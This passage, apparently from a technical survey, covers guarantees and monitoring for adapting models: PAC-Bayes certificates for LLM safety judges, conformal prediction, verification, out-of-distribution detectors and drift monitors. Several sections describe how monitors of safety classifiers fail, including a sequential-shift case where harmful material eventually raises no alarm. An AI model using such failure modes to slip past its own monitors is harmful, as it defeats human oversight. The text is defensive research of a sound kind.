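The square-root term is large unless there are very many tasks. If $\delta=0.05$ and meta-training has learned nothing, so that $P=P_0$, the term is 0.30 for 30 countries and 0.13 for 200, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 45,000 tasks. Learning makes the term larger, because $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ grows as $P$ moves away from $P_0$. With a divergence of 10, the term for 30 countries is 0.51.

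The other term, $\beta$, is the most that replacing one support example can change the loss on any query. A model that adapts in a few small gradient steps has a low $\beta$, which tightens the bound. Prototypes with one example per class have a high $\beta$. In an earlier section, replacing a clear stop sign with a foggy one made the two classes swap places, and the model misclassified an ordinary stop sign that it had previously classified correctly. If the loss counts errors, $\beta$ is 1 in this case, and the bound is no tighter than the trivial limit of 100% error.

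Farid and Majumdar observe that earlier work on meta-learning bounds did not report numerical values. They calculated some of these bounds on a toy classification problem and a small text benchmark, and found them loose or nearly useless. Their own bound was substantially tighter, but they also struggled to get an informative value on larger problems, so they used a reweighted version of the bound as a training penalty instead. The more recent *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) also makes a limited claim, describing its bound as a diagnostic that is informative when a model adapted to the start of a recording also fits the rest.

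The bound assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning* (2022), which derives several existing bounds as special cases, also assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from that distribution. If 30 countries copied their signs from one another, they provide fewer than 30 independent tasks, and the bound does not cover a country with an unrelated system of signs. Even when the assumptions hold, the bound limits only the average over tasks, so the model can still adapt badly to some of them.

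### Certificates for fine-tuned safety judges

PAC-Bayes bounds work much better for a single model that engineers fine-tune slightly and then leave unchanged. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) calculate these bounds for "judges", language models that label another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They fine-tune existing judges with up to 8 billion weights to apply new safety guidelines.

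The argument depends on how briefly one can describe the change. There are at most $2^{80}$ different changes that fit in 80 bits, which limits how well the best of them can match the training labels by luck. Let $\hat R$ be the error rate on the $n$ training examples, $R$ the true error rate, and $K$ the length of the description in bits, plus a few bits to record that length. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

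$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\Vert R)\le\frac{K\ln2+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}{n}$$

where $\mathrm{kl}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with probabilities $\hat R$ and $R$. The certificate is the largest $R$ that satisfies the inequality. The frozen base model costs no bits, provided that its developers did not train it on the same examples.

Ordinary LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, needs between 0.8 and 28 million bits. That is too many for a useful bound, even with the 300,567 labelled responses in the BeaverTails benchmark. Lamb and colleagues therefore train as little as one number per layer, round it to 2 bits and use the same scale for every layer. For a model with 32 layers, this takes 64 bits for the numbers and 16 for the scale. The table shows the results in per cent for one judge, Qwen3Guard 8B, with $\delta=0.05$.

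| Benchmark | Labelled examples | LoRA: test error | LoRA: certified limit | Compact: test error | Compact: certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7 | 100 | 15.8 | 36.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7 | 100 | 14.3 | 26.5 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11.2 | 100 | 15.1 | 17.8 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1 | 100 | 16.2 | 16.9 |

Across all five judges, the certified limits range from 16.9% to 22.6% on BeaverTails and from 36.0% to 39.5% on Egida. Obtaining such guarantees for modern language models is an achievement, but the certifiable judge makes more mistakes than the ordinary one in every row, including about 60% more on Egida.

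A held-out test would also give a tighter error limit on Egida. Suppose engineers hold out 300 of the 792 examples and train on the rest. Hoeffding's inequality, which Lamb and colleagues also discuss, adds $\sqrt{\ln(20)/600}\approx7$ points to the error on the held-out examples. Even if the smaller training set raised that error to 15%, the limit would be 22% instead of 36%. Lamb and colleagues object that held-out tests use up scarce labelled data and do not explain why a model generalises. The second objection matters to researchers, but a safety engineer mainly needs the lowest valid limit.

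Prompts count towards $K$ in the same way. Picking the best of 1,000 prompts on the labelled examples adds 10 bits, but a prompt that engineers wrote for the judge before seeing those examples adds nothing. The certificate stops applying if anyone changes the model under supervision, its decoding settings, its system prompt or the mix of users' prompts. Lamb and colleagues class all of these changes as distribution shift, which they exclude. A new certificate for the same judge needs a labelled sample from the new conditions. The certificate can cover jailbreak attempts, since Egida consists of them, but new kinds of attack would change the mix.

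### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right label. It works with any model. In the simplest version, engineers hold back $n$ labelled calibration examples and compute a score for each one that measures how badly the model fits the right label. They sort the scores and choose the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as a threshold. For a new query, the prediction set contains every label whose score does not exceed the threshold, and

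$$P(\text{right label in the set})\ge1-\alpha$$

This requires the calibration examples and the query to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. The score for the query's correct label is then equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks.

Suppose the score is the distance to the right class's prototype, and five calibration pictures have distances of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.9. If the threshold is the largest of these, 1.9, a query at a distance of 1.2 from "30", 1.7 from "80" and 4.0 from "stop" gets the set {30, 80}. The car can't tell which limit applies, but it can stay within both by driving at 30.

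The right label's score has a one in six chance of being larger than all five calibration scores, so this set has a guaranteed coverage of 5/6, or 83%. With $n$ calibration examples, the highest coverage a finite threshold can guarantee is $n/(n+1)$, so 99% coverage needs 99 examples and 99.9% needs 999. If engineers ask for 99% with only five, the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains every label, which satisfies the guarantee but doesn't help identify the right label.

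The five pictures that define the prototypes cannot also be used to calibrate this simple version, because a prototype lies closer to its own support pictures than to new ones. *Full* conformal prediction avoids the problem by adding the query to the support set under each possible label in turn and recalculating all the scores each time. This takes more computation, but the same five pictures can then be used for both purposes, although the 83% ceiling still applies.

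Even 83% is an average over possible calibration sets. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) points out that the coverage from any one set follows a beta distribution and may be below the target. With five examples, one set in twenty gives coverage below 55%. With 99 examples and a target of 99%, one set in twenty gives less than 97%. Engineers need 299 examples to be 95% confident that their own set gives at least 99% coverage. This is the same as the number of error-free test pictures that a validator needed earlier for a 1% error rate.

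The guarantee doesn't hold in fog if all the calibration pictures come from clear days. If fog adds 2 to every distance, the correct label's typical scores rise to between 2.3 and 3.9. These are all above the threshold of 1.9, so the prediction sets will usually leave out the correct label.

Adaptation itself can cause such a shift. Tabbara and colleagues study a controller that hands over to a backup controller when a learned estimate of safety gets too low. They use conformal prediction to choose the handover point, but changing that point also changes which situations the system encounters, so the calibration data no longer match those situations. They therefore calibrate a second time, on complete runs of the final system from randomly drawn starting states. Engineers would likewise have to calibrate a sign recogniser after adapting it.

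### Borrowing calibration data from other tasks

With five pictures from France and thousands from other countries, the obvious idea is to learn from the other countries how large the threshold should be. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, do this in three steps:

1. On one group of tasks, they train a few-shot model such as a prototypical network, together with a second model that reads a small support set and predicts the right threshold for that task.
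2. On a separate group of calibration tasks, each with plenty of labels, they check how often the predicted thresholds would have covered the right label. They then calculate a correction that brings coverage up to the target.
3. On the new task, they predict a threshold from its few examples, add the correction and form the prediction sets as usual.

The correction makes up for poor predictions in the second step, so the guarantee holds however bad the two models are, and bad models only make the sets larger. Fisch and colleagues report substantially smaller sets than standard conformal prediction gives with the same few examples, on image classification, text classification and chemical property prediction. They cite a recommendation of at least a few hundred calibration examples for the standard method, and describe 16 examples as a typical few-shot case.

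Whole tasks now have to be exchangeable, and the number of tasks limits the coverage that can be guaranteed. Suppose the correction is the largest that any of 30 calibration countries needed. A thirty-first country has one chance in 31 of needing a larger correction, and in the worst case all its prediction sets could be wrong. Thirty countries can therefore guarantee at most about 97% coverage, however many pictures each supplies, and guaranteeing 99% requires 99 countries.

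Fisch and colleagues define coverage as an average over tasks, so a maker that sells in only one country gets no guarantee for that country.

### Limiting the damage from bad support examples

Certified few-shot classification methods such as FCert address a narrower problem. They guarantee that a query's predicted label stays the same as long as no more than a stated number of support examples are corrupted, regardless of how they are corrupted.

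A simple version replaces the average with a median. The recogniser finds the median distance from the query to each class's support pictures and chooses the class with the smallest median. If the stop signs are again at 1, 2 and 3 on the line and the yield signs at 7, 8 and 9, a query at 4 has a median distance of 2 from the stop signs and 4 from the yield signs, so the label is "stop". One bad stop picture can raise the first median to 3 at most, and one bad yield picture can lower the second to 3 at most. Neither changes the label, so the recogniser can certify this answer against one bad picture.

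For a query at 5.5, the medians are 3.5 and 2.5, and the label is "yield". A single bad picture could make the medians equal, so this answer gets no certificate even if it is right. Engineers should therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of queries whose answers are both right and certified. If the recogniser correctly labels queries at 2, 4, 5.5 and 8, its accuracy is 100% but its certified accuracy is 75%.

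The certificate compares the given support set with every set that differs from it in one picture. If fog has already moved the third stop sign to 9, the query at 4 still gets the right label, because its median distance is 3 to the stop signs and 4 to the other class. But changing one more picture could raise the first median to 5, so the label can no longer be certified. A bad picture in the support set can therefore reduce certified accuracy without reducing accuracy.

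A median of five support pictures per class can tolerate two bad ones, and a median of three can tolerate one. No certificate is possible with only one or two pictures. The certificate also doesn't help if the photographer took all five pictures in fog. It is based on no assumptions about the queries, so it cannot show that the label is right. A recogniser can give a certified wrong answer on every foggy query because its clean support pictures came from a sunny day.

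### What formal verification proves

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds for most queries, whereas formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For example, it could prove that a classifier scores "stop" above every other label on a particular picture of a stop sign and on every version of that picture in which no pixel changes by more than 1%.

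*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde et al., 2026) explains the two main approaches to verifying a neural network. A complete verifier calculates the worst case exactly, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. An incomplete verifier calculates an upper bound on the worst case, which is much faster but sometimes fails to prove a true property. Both are sound, meaning that they never prove a false property. A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that a property is true.

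Interval bound propagation is a simple incomplete method. Suppose a network has one input $x$ and two hidden units, which compute $4x$ and $x$. The output is the first minus the second, and a positive output means "stop". For every $x$ between 1 and 2, the first unit is at least 4 and the second is at most 2, so the output is at least 2, and the property holds. The true minimum is 3, but the method gives 2 because it combines the first unit's value at $x=1$ with the second's at $x=2$, although both units always receive the same $x$. In a deep network, the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

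The same calculation can cover changes to the weights. Suppose each of the two hidden weights moves by up to $a$ in either direction. The first unit is then at least $4-a$, the second at most $2(1+a)$, and the output at least $2-3a$. This is positive for any $a$ below 2/3, so a single proof covers every network whose hidden weights are within 0.66 of the original ones. After fine-tuning, engineers only need to check that the new weights are within this range. Larger changes may still be safe, as changes of up to 1.5 are in this example, but they need a new proof.

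*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) bounds safe weight updates with a ball instead of a box. If the system has a safety margin $m$, and one unit of weight change reduces it by at most $L$, then every update of length below $m/L$ is safe. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model, with 147,456 trainable weights, this rule accepted 35% of the safe updates. However, $L$ was estimated in that test, so the rule could also accept unsafe updates if the true value is higher. With values of $L$ derived mathematically, the guarantee was unconditional but covered only 17,408 weights.

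Scrivens proves that a classifier trained to tell safe updates from unsafe ones cannot have an error rate of zero if the two kinds overlap in the features it uses. It must then either accept some unsafe updates or reject every update. This limits the classifier as an alternative to rejecting 65% of safe updates, which may seem wasteful.

### SafeAdapt: fine-tuning inside a verified region

If the weights are checked only after fine-tuning, they may turn out to be outside the verified box, and the fine-tuning will have been wasted. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead keeps the weights inside the box throughout fine-tuning. It applies this method to reinforcement learning policies that must adapt to a second task.

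Engineers supply a rule that marks which actions are unsafe in which states of the original task, such as stepping towards an adjacent hole. The method lists every state that has at least one unsafe action. Using interval bounds, it then looks for the largest box of weights around the original policy within which every policy takes a safe action in all of these states. Fine-tuning proceeds as usual, except that after each gradient step the method moves any weight outside the box back to the edge.

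To make the search possible, Anisimov and colleagues use a slightly stricter condition than safety. If a state has $M$ safe actions, their combined probability must exceed $M/(M+1)$. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the combined probability of the safe actions must exceed 75%. At least one safe action then has a probability above 25%, and the unsafe one is below 25%, so a policy that always takes its most probable action will take a safe one.

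One test was Frozen Lake, a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The second task moved the holes. The comparison included ordinary fine-tuning and elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the first task but sets no hard limit. The table gives averages over ten runs on a four-by-four grid.

| Method | Old lake: risky states with a safe action | Old lake: safe journeys | New lake: goal reached |
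|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the policy chose a safe action in 88% of the risky states, yet only 10% of its journeys were safe, because a journey can pass through one of the remaining 12%. In the other test, where the agent collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones, both alternatives to SafeAdapt became unsafe in 7% of risky states, but none of their journeys happened to pass through those states. SafeAdapt was safe in every risky state and earned as much reward on the new task as ordinary fine-tuning. On lakes of up to 8×8 squares, it stayed safe on the old task but performed modestly worse on the new one at the largest size.

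The guarantee covers only safety on the old task. It does not prevent the agent from falling into the new holes or ensure that the box contains a policy that can reach the new goal. In Frozen Lake, the agent receives a signal that identifies the task, so it can learn to behave differently on the two lakes. A British recogniser with no input for the country could not make this distinction between countries, so the box would also preserve its wrong reading of a French 50.

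The method also needs a complete list of risky states, which is easy to write for a grid but impossible for camera images. Anisimov and colleagues limit their claims to finite sets of states and actions. They warn that interval bounds may make the box too small to be useful in larger networks.

### A bound for a shift of limited size

None of these guarantees relates the error rate under new conditions to the error rate under old ones. Gokavarapu and colleagues try to do so. Let $R_P$ be the expected loss under the old conditions and $R_Q$ the expected loss under the new ones. Their bound is

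$$R_Q\le R_P+\rho L$$

The guarantee needs a limit on the shift and a limit on the model's sensitivity. The first, $\rho$, is the smallest average distance the old inputs would have to move to become the new ones. This is the same idea as the optimal transport used earlier to match support examples to foggy queries. The second, $L$, is the most that the loss can change when an input moves by one unit, and sound verification methods can supply it. Both are needed because the new inputs could be anything without a limit on the shift, and even a tiny shift could make every answer wrong without a limit on sensitivity.

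Suppose the expected loss in clear weather is 0.02, light fog moves the images by 0.1 on average, and the sensitivity is 0.5. The expected loss in fog is then at most $0.02+0.1\times0.5=0.07$. If fine-tuning raises the sensitivity to 5, the bound rises to 0.52, even if the loss in clear weather stays the same. The bound requires a loss that varies smoothly with the model's output, so it does not apply directly to a count of right and wrong labels.

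However, the derivation has a gap because it calculates $L$ from the network alone, without accounting for how the correct label changes between images. A recogniser that outputs "stop" for every image has a sensitivity $L$ of zero. Its error rate is 1% on a road where 99% of the signs are stop signs and 1% are yield signs, but 100% on a road with only yield signs. The formula still gives a limit of 1% for the second road, because $\rho$ is multiplied by zero.

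A correct version must also limit how quickly the right label can change. If pictures of different signs are always at least 5 units apart, adding $1/5$ to $L$ is enough. The bound in the fog example then rises from 0.07 to $0.02+0.1\times0.7=0.09$.

Gokavarapu and colleagues explicitly assume that the correct label for any given input stays the same. Crossing from Britain into France violates this assumption. For a 50 sign, $\rho$ is zero, so the bound stays at the British error rate even though every reading is now wrong. Even for fog, engineers have to establish $\rho$ from images taken in that fog, and the car would need monitoring to check that the actual fog stays within the limit.

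The table lists the guarantees with their main assumptions and an example of a shift that breaks each.

| Guarantee | What it limits | Main assumptions | Result | Shift that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, meta-learning | Average loss over new tasks | Tasks are independent draws from one distribution | Term for few tasks is at least 0.30 with 30 tasks (calculated) | A country with an unrelated system of signs |
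| PAC-Bayes, fine-tuned judge | Error rate of one adapted model | Short description of the change; same data in use | At most 16.9% with 300,567 examples, 36.0% with 792 | A new generator, system prompt or mix of prompts |
| Conformal prediction | How often the set misses the right label | Calibration examples and queries are exchangeable | 83% coverage from 5 examples; 99% needs 99 (calculated) | Clear calibration pictures, foggy queries |
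| Conformal prediction with other tasks | The same, averaged over tasks | Tasks are exchangeable | About 97% coverage from 30 calibration tasks (calculated) | A country unlike the calibration countries |
| Certified few-shot classification | Effect of a few bad support examples | No more than a stated number are bad | Two bad pictures in five tolerated with a median (calculated) | Fog in all support pictures, or in the queries |
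| SafeAdapt | Unsafe actions on the old task | Complete list of risky states; most probable action taken | 100% of risky states safe on two small grids | New hazards on the new task |
| Bound under shift | Expected loss after a shift | Limited shift and sensitivity; labels stay the same and change slowly between inputs | 0.09 in the fog example (calculated) | A familiar sign with a new meaning |

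## Monitoring an adapting model in operation

The bound for fog holds only while the fog stays within a stated limit, so the car has to measure conditions as it drives. If the car also adapts its model, engineers have to design a cycle of checks around the adaptation. When the car detects that conditions have changed, it checks whether it is allowed to adapt to this kind of change. If so, it adapts the model, checks the result, and then either uses the adapted model or falls back on something simpler.

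The car detects by satellite positioning that it has crossed the French border. The maker has approved adaptation for France, so the car loads five labelled pictures of each French sign and computes new prototypes. It tests them on more labelled French pictures, and if it gets too many wrong, it stops reading speed limits and tells the driver. This is fairly easy because the maker expected the change and a map shows where it happens. But the car has to detect an unknown sign, or fog that thickens over ten minutes, from its camera images.

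### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how well each input fits the data the model knows, and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. The field has several overlapping names for this. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) uses "novelty detection" when all the known data count as one class, and "open-set recognition" when the system must also tell the known classes apart, but notes that researchers use the terms interchangeably. Safety engineers use "novelty" in a practical sense, for inputs that a component cannot reliably process. The National Academies want every learned component to have a novelty detector that raises an alarm on such inputs.

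A separate detector checks whether the system has left its operational design domain. The Academies' example is a driver-assistance system for motorways in daylight and good weather. Its domain detector could combine satellite positioning with camera measurements of light, fog and rain. The two detectors can give different results. An unknown sign on a sunny motorway is novel, but the system is still inside its domain. At night the system is outside its domain, even if the camera sees only an ordinary stop sign that the model recognises.

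For CLIP, the obvious novelty score is the probability of the best label. In an earlier example, it was higher for an unknown sign, with similarities of 0.20 and 0.17 to the labels "30" and "80", than for a real 30 sign, with 0.30 and 0.28. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, distinguish two kinds of evidence in these similarities:

$$\text{level}=\max_k c(x,t_k),\qquad \text{sharpness}=\max_k c(x,t_k)-\operatorname*{mean}_k c(x,t_k)$$

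The real sign has a level of 0.30 and a sharpness of 0.01, and the unknown sign has 0.20 and 0.015. Level ranks the two signs correctly, but sharpness ranks them in reverse. On ImageNet, sharpness works better, because a known image usually matches one of the 1,000 class names much more closely than the rest.

### How often the detectors miss

Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known inputs, then measure the share of unknown inputs it also accepts. The table gives this miss rate in per cent for some detectors that De la Jara and colleagues tested with CLIP on four sets of known images. MaxLogit uses level and MCM uses sharpness. The Mahalanobis detector measures an image's distance from clusters of known images, without needing their labels. NegLabel checks whether an image matches any of about 10,000 words for other things better than it matches the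 known classes.

| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 (small photos) | CIFAR-100 (small photos) | MNIST (digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 72.7 | 14.5 | 61.5 | 23.5 |
| MCM | 60.0 | 19.4 | 82.4 | 30.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.6 | 18.1 | 37.7 | 0.2 |
| NegLabel | 46.2 | 36.1 | 88.7 | 69.0 |
| MCM with added guard | 53.9 | 11.5 | 56.8 | 16.0 |

The Mahalanobis detector catches nearly all unknown images when the known images are digits, but almost none when the known images come from ImageNet. Across 17 sets of known images, each of the seven detectors had a miss rate of at least 89% on at least one set. Replacing CLIP with another image-text model could also change which detector was best. A maker therefore has to test detectors on its own signs with its own model rather than choose one from a published ranking.

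The team's remedy is the guard in the last row, which rejects an image if the original score, the level or the sharpness is unusually low compared with known images. The guard improved results for 61 of 65 combinations of detector and dataset, and needed no examples of unknown images. In the few cases that got worse, one noisy score had overridden a good detector.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, report lower miss rates for a newer zero-shot detector than for MCM. With ImageNet as the known data, the new detector missed 13.2% of images in the "far" test, where the unknown images differ clearly from the known ones, and 52.9% in the harder "near" test. MCM missed 68.5% and 79.0%. A few labelled examples do not necessarily lower the miss rate. On an older ImageNet benchmark, the few-shot detector LoCoOp missed 28.7%, compared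 with 12.8% for the new zero-shot detector. However, De la Jara and colleagues found that the benchmark's "unknown" data include a duplicate of an ImageNet image.

An unknown road sign looks a lot like known ones, so the near result is more relevant. Suppose a car passes 1,000 signs, one of them unknown. A threshold that accepts 95% of known signs produces about 50 false alarms and gives the car a 47% chance of detecting the unknown sign. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would then come from an unknown sign, so a car that adapted at every alarm would mostly be adapting to known signs.

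Hu and colleagues' detector also adapts as it runs. It starts with text vectors for known and unknown classes and moves them towards the test images it classifies confidently, so its score for one sign depends on the signs before it. If it confidently mistakes an unknown sign for a known one, it can move its known-class vectors towards that sign and become more likely to accept the next sign of that kind as known. Engineers would therefore have to monitor the detector too.

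### Why engineers cannot check the detectors in advance

To detect a novel object, a network must represent it differently from the objects it knows. The National Academies point out that deep networks are "lazy" because they learn only the features their training task requires. For example, if every warning sign in the training data has a red border, a network can learn to recognise the signs without representing the border's colour. If a road authority then introduces a sign with the same shape and picture but a blue border, the network may give it the same internal vector as the old sign, in which case no threshold can separate the two.

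Training on more varied data makes this less likely, but developers can't know whether the data vary in every way that will matter. The tests with held-back unfamiliar objects mentioned earlier don't resolve this uncertainty, because they are valid only if those objects resemble the ones the car will meet. It is also hard to keep a set of novel objects, because engineers who have pictures of an object will usually want to train the recogniser on it, and then it is no longer novel.

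For the domain detector, engineers try to "surround" the domain with examples of every way the car could leave it. Independent teams can collect the test data, which makes it less likely that everyone misses the same case. Still, according to the National Academies' Finding 3-7, both detectors rely on the assumption that the training data vary in all the important directions along which novel and out-of-domain inputs will arise, which nobody can check before deployment. In their research agenda, the National Academies call for public benchmark datasets for both kinds of detector. Better benchmarks would expose bad detectors but could not prove that the assumption holds for a particular road.

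The rest of the car therefore has to cope with missed detections. When the vision system is unsure about an object 100 metres ahead, the Academies suggest that the car slow down and move closer until the system can recognise the object, or turn up its headlights at night. Fine-tuning also changes the internal vectors that many detectors rely on, so engineers have to set the detector's threshold again after each adaptation.

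### When changed behaviour is correct

A sudden change in behaviour is good evidence of a fault in a conventional system, but weaker evidence in an adapting model, which is supposed to change its behaviour. Suppose a monitor compares the adapted sign recogniser with the base model and raises an alarm when they disagree on more than 5% of signs. If 40% of the signs in France are speed limits, an adaptation that correctly changes the answers for those signs sets off the alarm. The engineers could raise the threshold to 50%, but the monitor would then miss an adaptation that also swaps stop and yield signs. If those make up another 8% of signs, only 48% of the answers would change.

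Engineers can monitor adaptation better if they list beforehand which answers should change and which should not. At the border, for example, the answers for speed limits must change, but those for stop and yield signs must stay the same. Ullrich and colleagues describe wanted and unwanted changes with the sensitivity and robustness properties from an earlier section. A monitor with this list rejects the swapped signs, and it also rejects a recogniser that still reads a French 50 as 80 km/h. The base model can serve as a reference for the answers that should stay the same. Engineers cannot prepare such a list for a change that nobody foresaw.

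Labelled pictures held back from the support set can show whether the new answers are right, but there have to be enough of them. A recogniser that misreads 20% of signs has a 33% chance of getting five held-back pictures all right. With 20 pictures the chance falls to about 1%, but a good recogniser that misreads only 1% of signs would then fail 18% of the time by getting at least one wrong. If the same photographer took the support set and the held-back pictures on one sunny afternoon, the check would also be a poor test of how well the recogniser reads signs in fog.

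A limit on how much the model's behaviour may change can be checked without labels. If the limit allows each update to change 2% of the answers relative to the previous version, 20 updates can change up to 40% without any single update exceeding it. Comparing every update with the last approved version prevents this drift, but also blocks some useful long-term adaptation.

If a check fails, the car can return to the last approved version, provided the maker has stored everything that determines the behaviour, including the weights, support set, prompt, stored statistics and detector thresholds. Returning to an old version is only safe if that version suits the present conditions. If the car is still in France, restoring the version approved for Britain brings back a recogniser that reads every French speed limit wrongly, so the car should stop reading limits instead.

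### Monitoring without labels

A car can check some of its predictions against what happens next. If it predicts where a pedestrian will walk, it can observe the actual path a few seconds later, and the National Academies suggest using such feedback to recalibrate confidence during operation. The car usually gets no such feedback when it misreads a sign.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor for models that keep adapting to unlabelled inputs. Such models can collapse to almost zero accuracy without outward signs. The monitor compares the adapted model's average error since deployment with the base model's error on labelled data from the original conditions, and raises an alarm when a lower bound on the first exceeds an upper bound on the second by more than a stated tolerance.

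Since there are no new labels, the monitor infers errors from the model's uncertainty. Let $F$ be the share of new inputs on which the adapted model is uncertain, and $F_0$ the share of the original labelled inputs on which the base model was uncertain but right. For classification errors, the simplest form of the bound is

$$\text{average error}\ge F-F_0$$

Suppose the base model misread 6% of the British pictures and was uncertain but right on 3%. In France, the adapted model is uncertain on 20% of signs, so its error rate is at least 17% (20% minus 3%). This is above the limit of 11% (the original 6% plus a tolerance of 5 points), so the monitor raises an alarm. In practice, the monitor also allows for sampling error. What counts as "uncertain" can change with each adaptation, so the method resets the uncertainty threshold each time using the original labelled pictures.

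The bound assumes that the share of uncertain but right answers does not grow by more than the share of confident mistakes. Under this assumption, the method limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but it does not guarantee that the monitor will detect a real failure. A recogniser that confidently reads every French 50 sign as 80 km/h may be no more uncertain than it was on signs from its home country, in which case the monitor would raise no alarm. Schirmer and colleagues report that their monitor reliably detected excessive error across several datasets, kinds of shift and adaptation methods, but uncertainty is a poor indicator of error when a familiar sign has a new meaning.

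Averaging the error rate over all batches since deployment also delays the alarm. Suppose a model has had an error rate of 5% over 1,000 batches, and the rate then jumps to 95%. If the alarm limit is 10%, the running average crosses it only after another 59 batches, even if the monitor has every label.

*WATCH* (2025) presents a monitor that adjusts to mild shifts and raises an alarm for harmful ones. It also tracks the inputs separately. If the main alarm goes off but the inputs look normal, the likely cause is concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, as with the French 50. A monitor needs some correct labels from the new conditions to detect this kind of shift.

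### Repairing a classifier within a labelling budget

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested nearly the whole cycle on a safety classifier, a model that labels a chatbot's exchanges as safe or unsafe. Their method leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and adds two small linear models that read its internal state. One estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other the probability that an "unsafe" verdict is wrong. The system then reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. Using separate models for the two verdicts beat using a shared one in all 60 paired comparisons. This makes sense because a wrong "safe" verdict lets harmful content through, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless.

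The same estimates serve as a monitor. If the number of probable errors rises for long enough, the monitor raises an alarm, and the team labels 300 new examples, refits the small models and tests them on a separate block of 300. The team accepts the repair if the share of unsafe items caught is no more than 5 percentage points lower than before the shift, and the share of safe items blocked is no more than 5 points higher. Otherwise it labels more examples, up to four batches in all. If the repair still fails, the team fine-tunes the classifier.

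Sandoval and Topcu simulated shifts by gradually mixing in one of ten kinds of harmful material that the small models had not trained on, with ten runs for each kind. The monitor detected the shift in all 100 runs, typically when the new material had reached 11.5% of the traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without a shift (15.6%). A simpler monitor that used only the classifier's scores detected every shift slightly later, at 13.4%, and had no false alarms in 90 runs. For detection alone, the simpler monitor may be the better choice.

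Within the labelling budget, the method repaired 79 of 100 cases, 64 of them at the first attempt, and used a median of 600 labels. With all the available labels, it repaired 87. This is a good result for a few hundred labels, but the accepted update caught a larger share of unsafe items than the previous version in only 44 of the 79 repaired cases. The acceptance test is also noisy, with a standard error of 3 to 7 percentage points on that share. If the standard error is 5 points, an update that is really 10 points worse than the old standard has a 16% chance of passing this part of the test on one attempt. Further attempts on the same test block increase the chance that such an update passes.

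As a last resort, the team tried fine-tuning the classifier on one case that the small models could not repair. After fine-tuning, the classifier itself caught 6.3 percentage points more of the unsafe items, but in four of five runs it blocked too many safe ones. Refitting the small models on top of the fine-tuned classifier brought all five runs back within the limits, so fine-tuning needed both a second adaptation and a new check.

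The most worrying result came from introducing several new kinds of material one after another. After each repair, the monitor treated the new mixture as normal, and a monitor that does this can gradually lose its reference point. Two of five such sequences ended when a new kind of harmful material caused no alarm. Without an alarm nobody labelled anything, so nobody could tell whether the missed change had done harm. In the longest sequence, more than half of the "normal" traffic was by then attack material.

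Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that they have not tested natural shifts and that the method needs access to the classifier's internal state. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, supplied the labels for training and the acceptance tests. A car maker would need people to label the signs, and its car would have to drive safely in the meantime.

### Falling back on a simpler controller

The simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, which may be learned or adaptive, with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller normally operates the system, but a switch transfers control to the simple one before the system reaches a state in which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe.

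Suppose the simple controller can only brake, at 6 m/s², and the switch runs a check every 0.1 seconds. A car is approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s. Before the next check, the adaptive controller could make the car accelerate at up to 3 m/s², so the car could travel about 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s. It would then need $20.3^2/(2\times6)\approx34.3$ metres to stop. The switch must hand over to the simple controller while the obstacle is still at least about 36.4 metres away.

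On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², it would need 70.7 metres to stop. If the switch still uses the value for a dry road, the car will hit the obstacle at about 52 km/h. The shift that made adaptation necessary can therefore also make the fallback unsafe. Engineers must know the minimum braking force they can rely on, the worst command the adaptive controller can give between checks, and the set of states from which the simple controller can recover.

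A safety filter intervenes more gently. It takes the adaptive controller's command $u_a$ and replaces it with the closest command that keeps the system in a safe set of states $\mathcal S$:

$$u=\arg\min_v\lVert v-u_a\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x,v)\in\mathcal S$$

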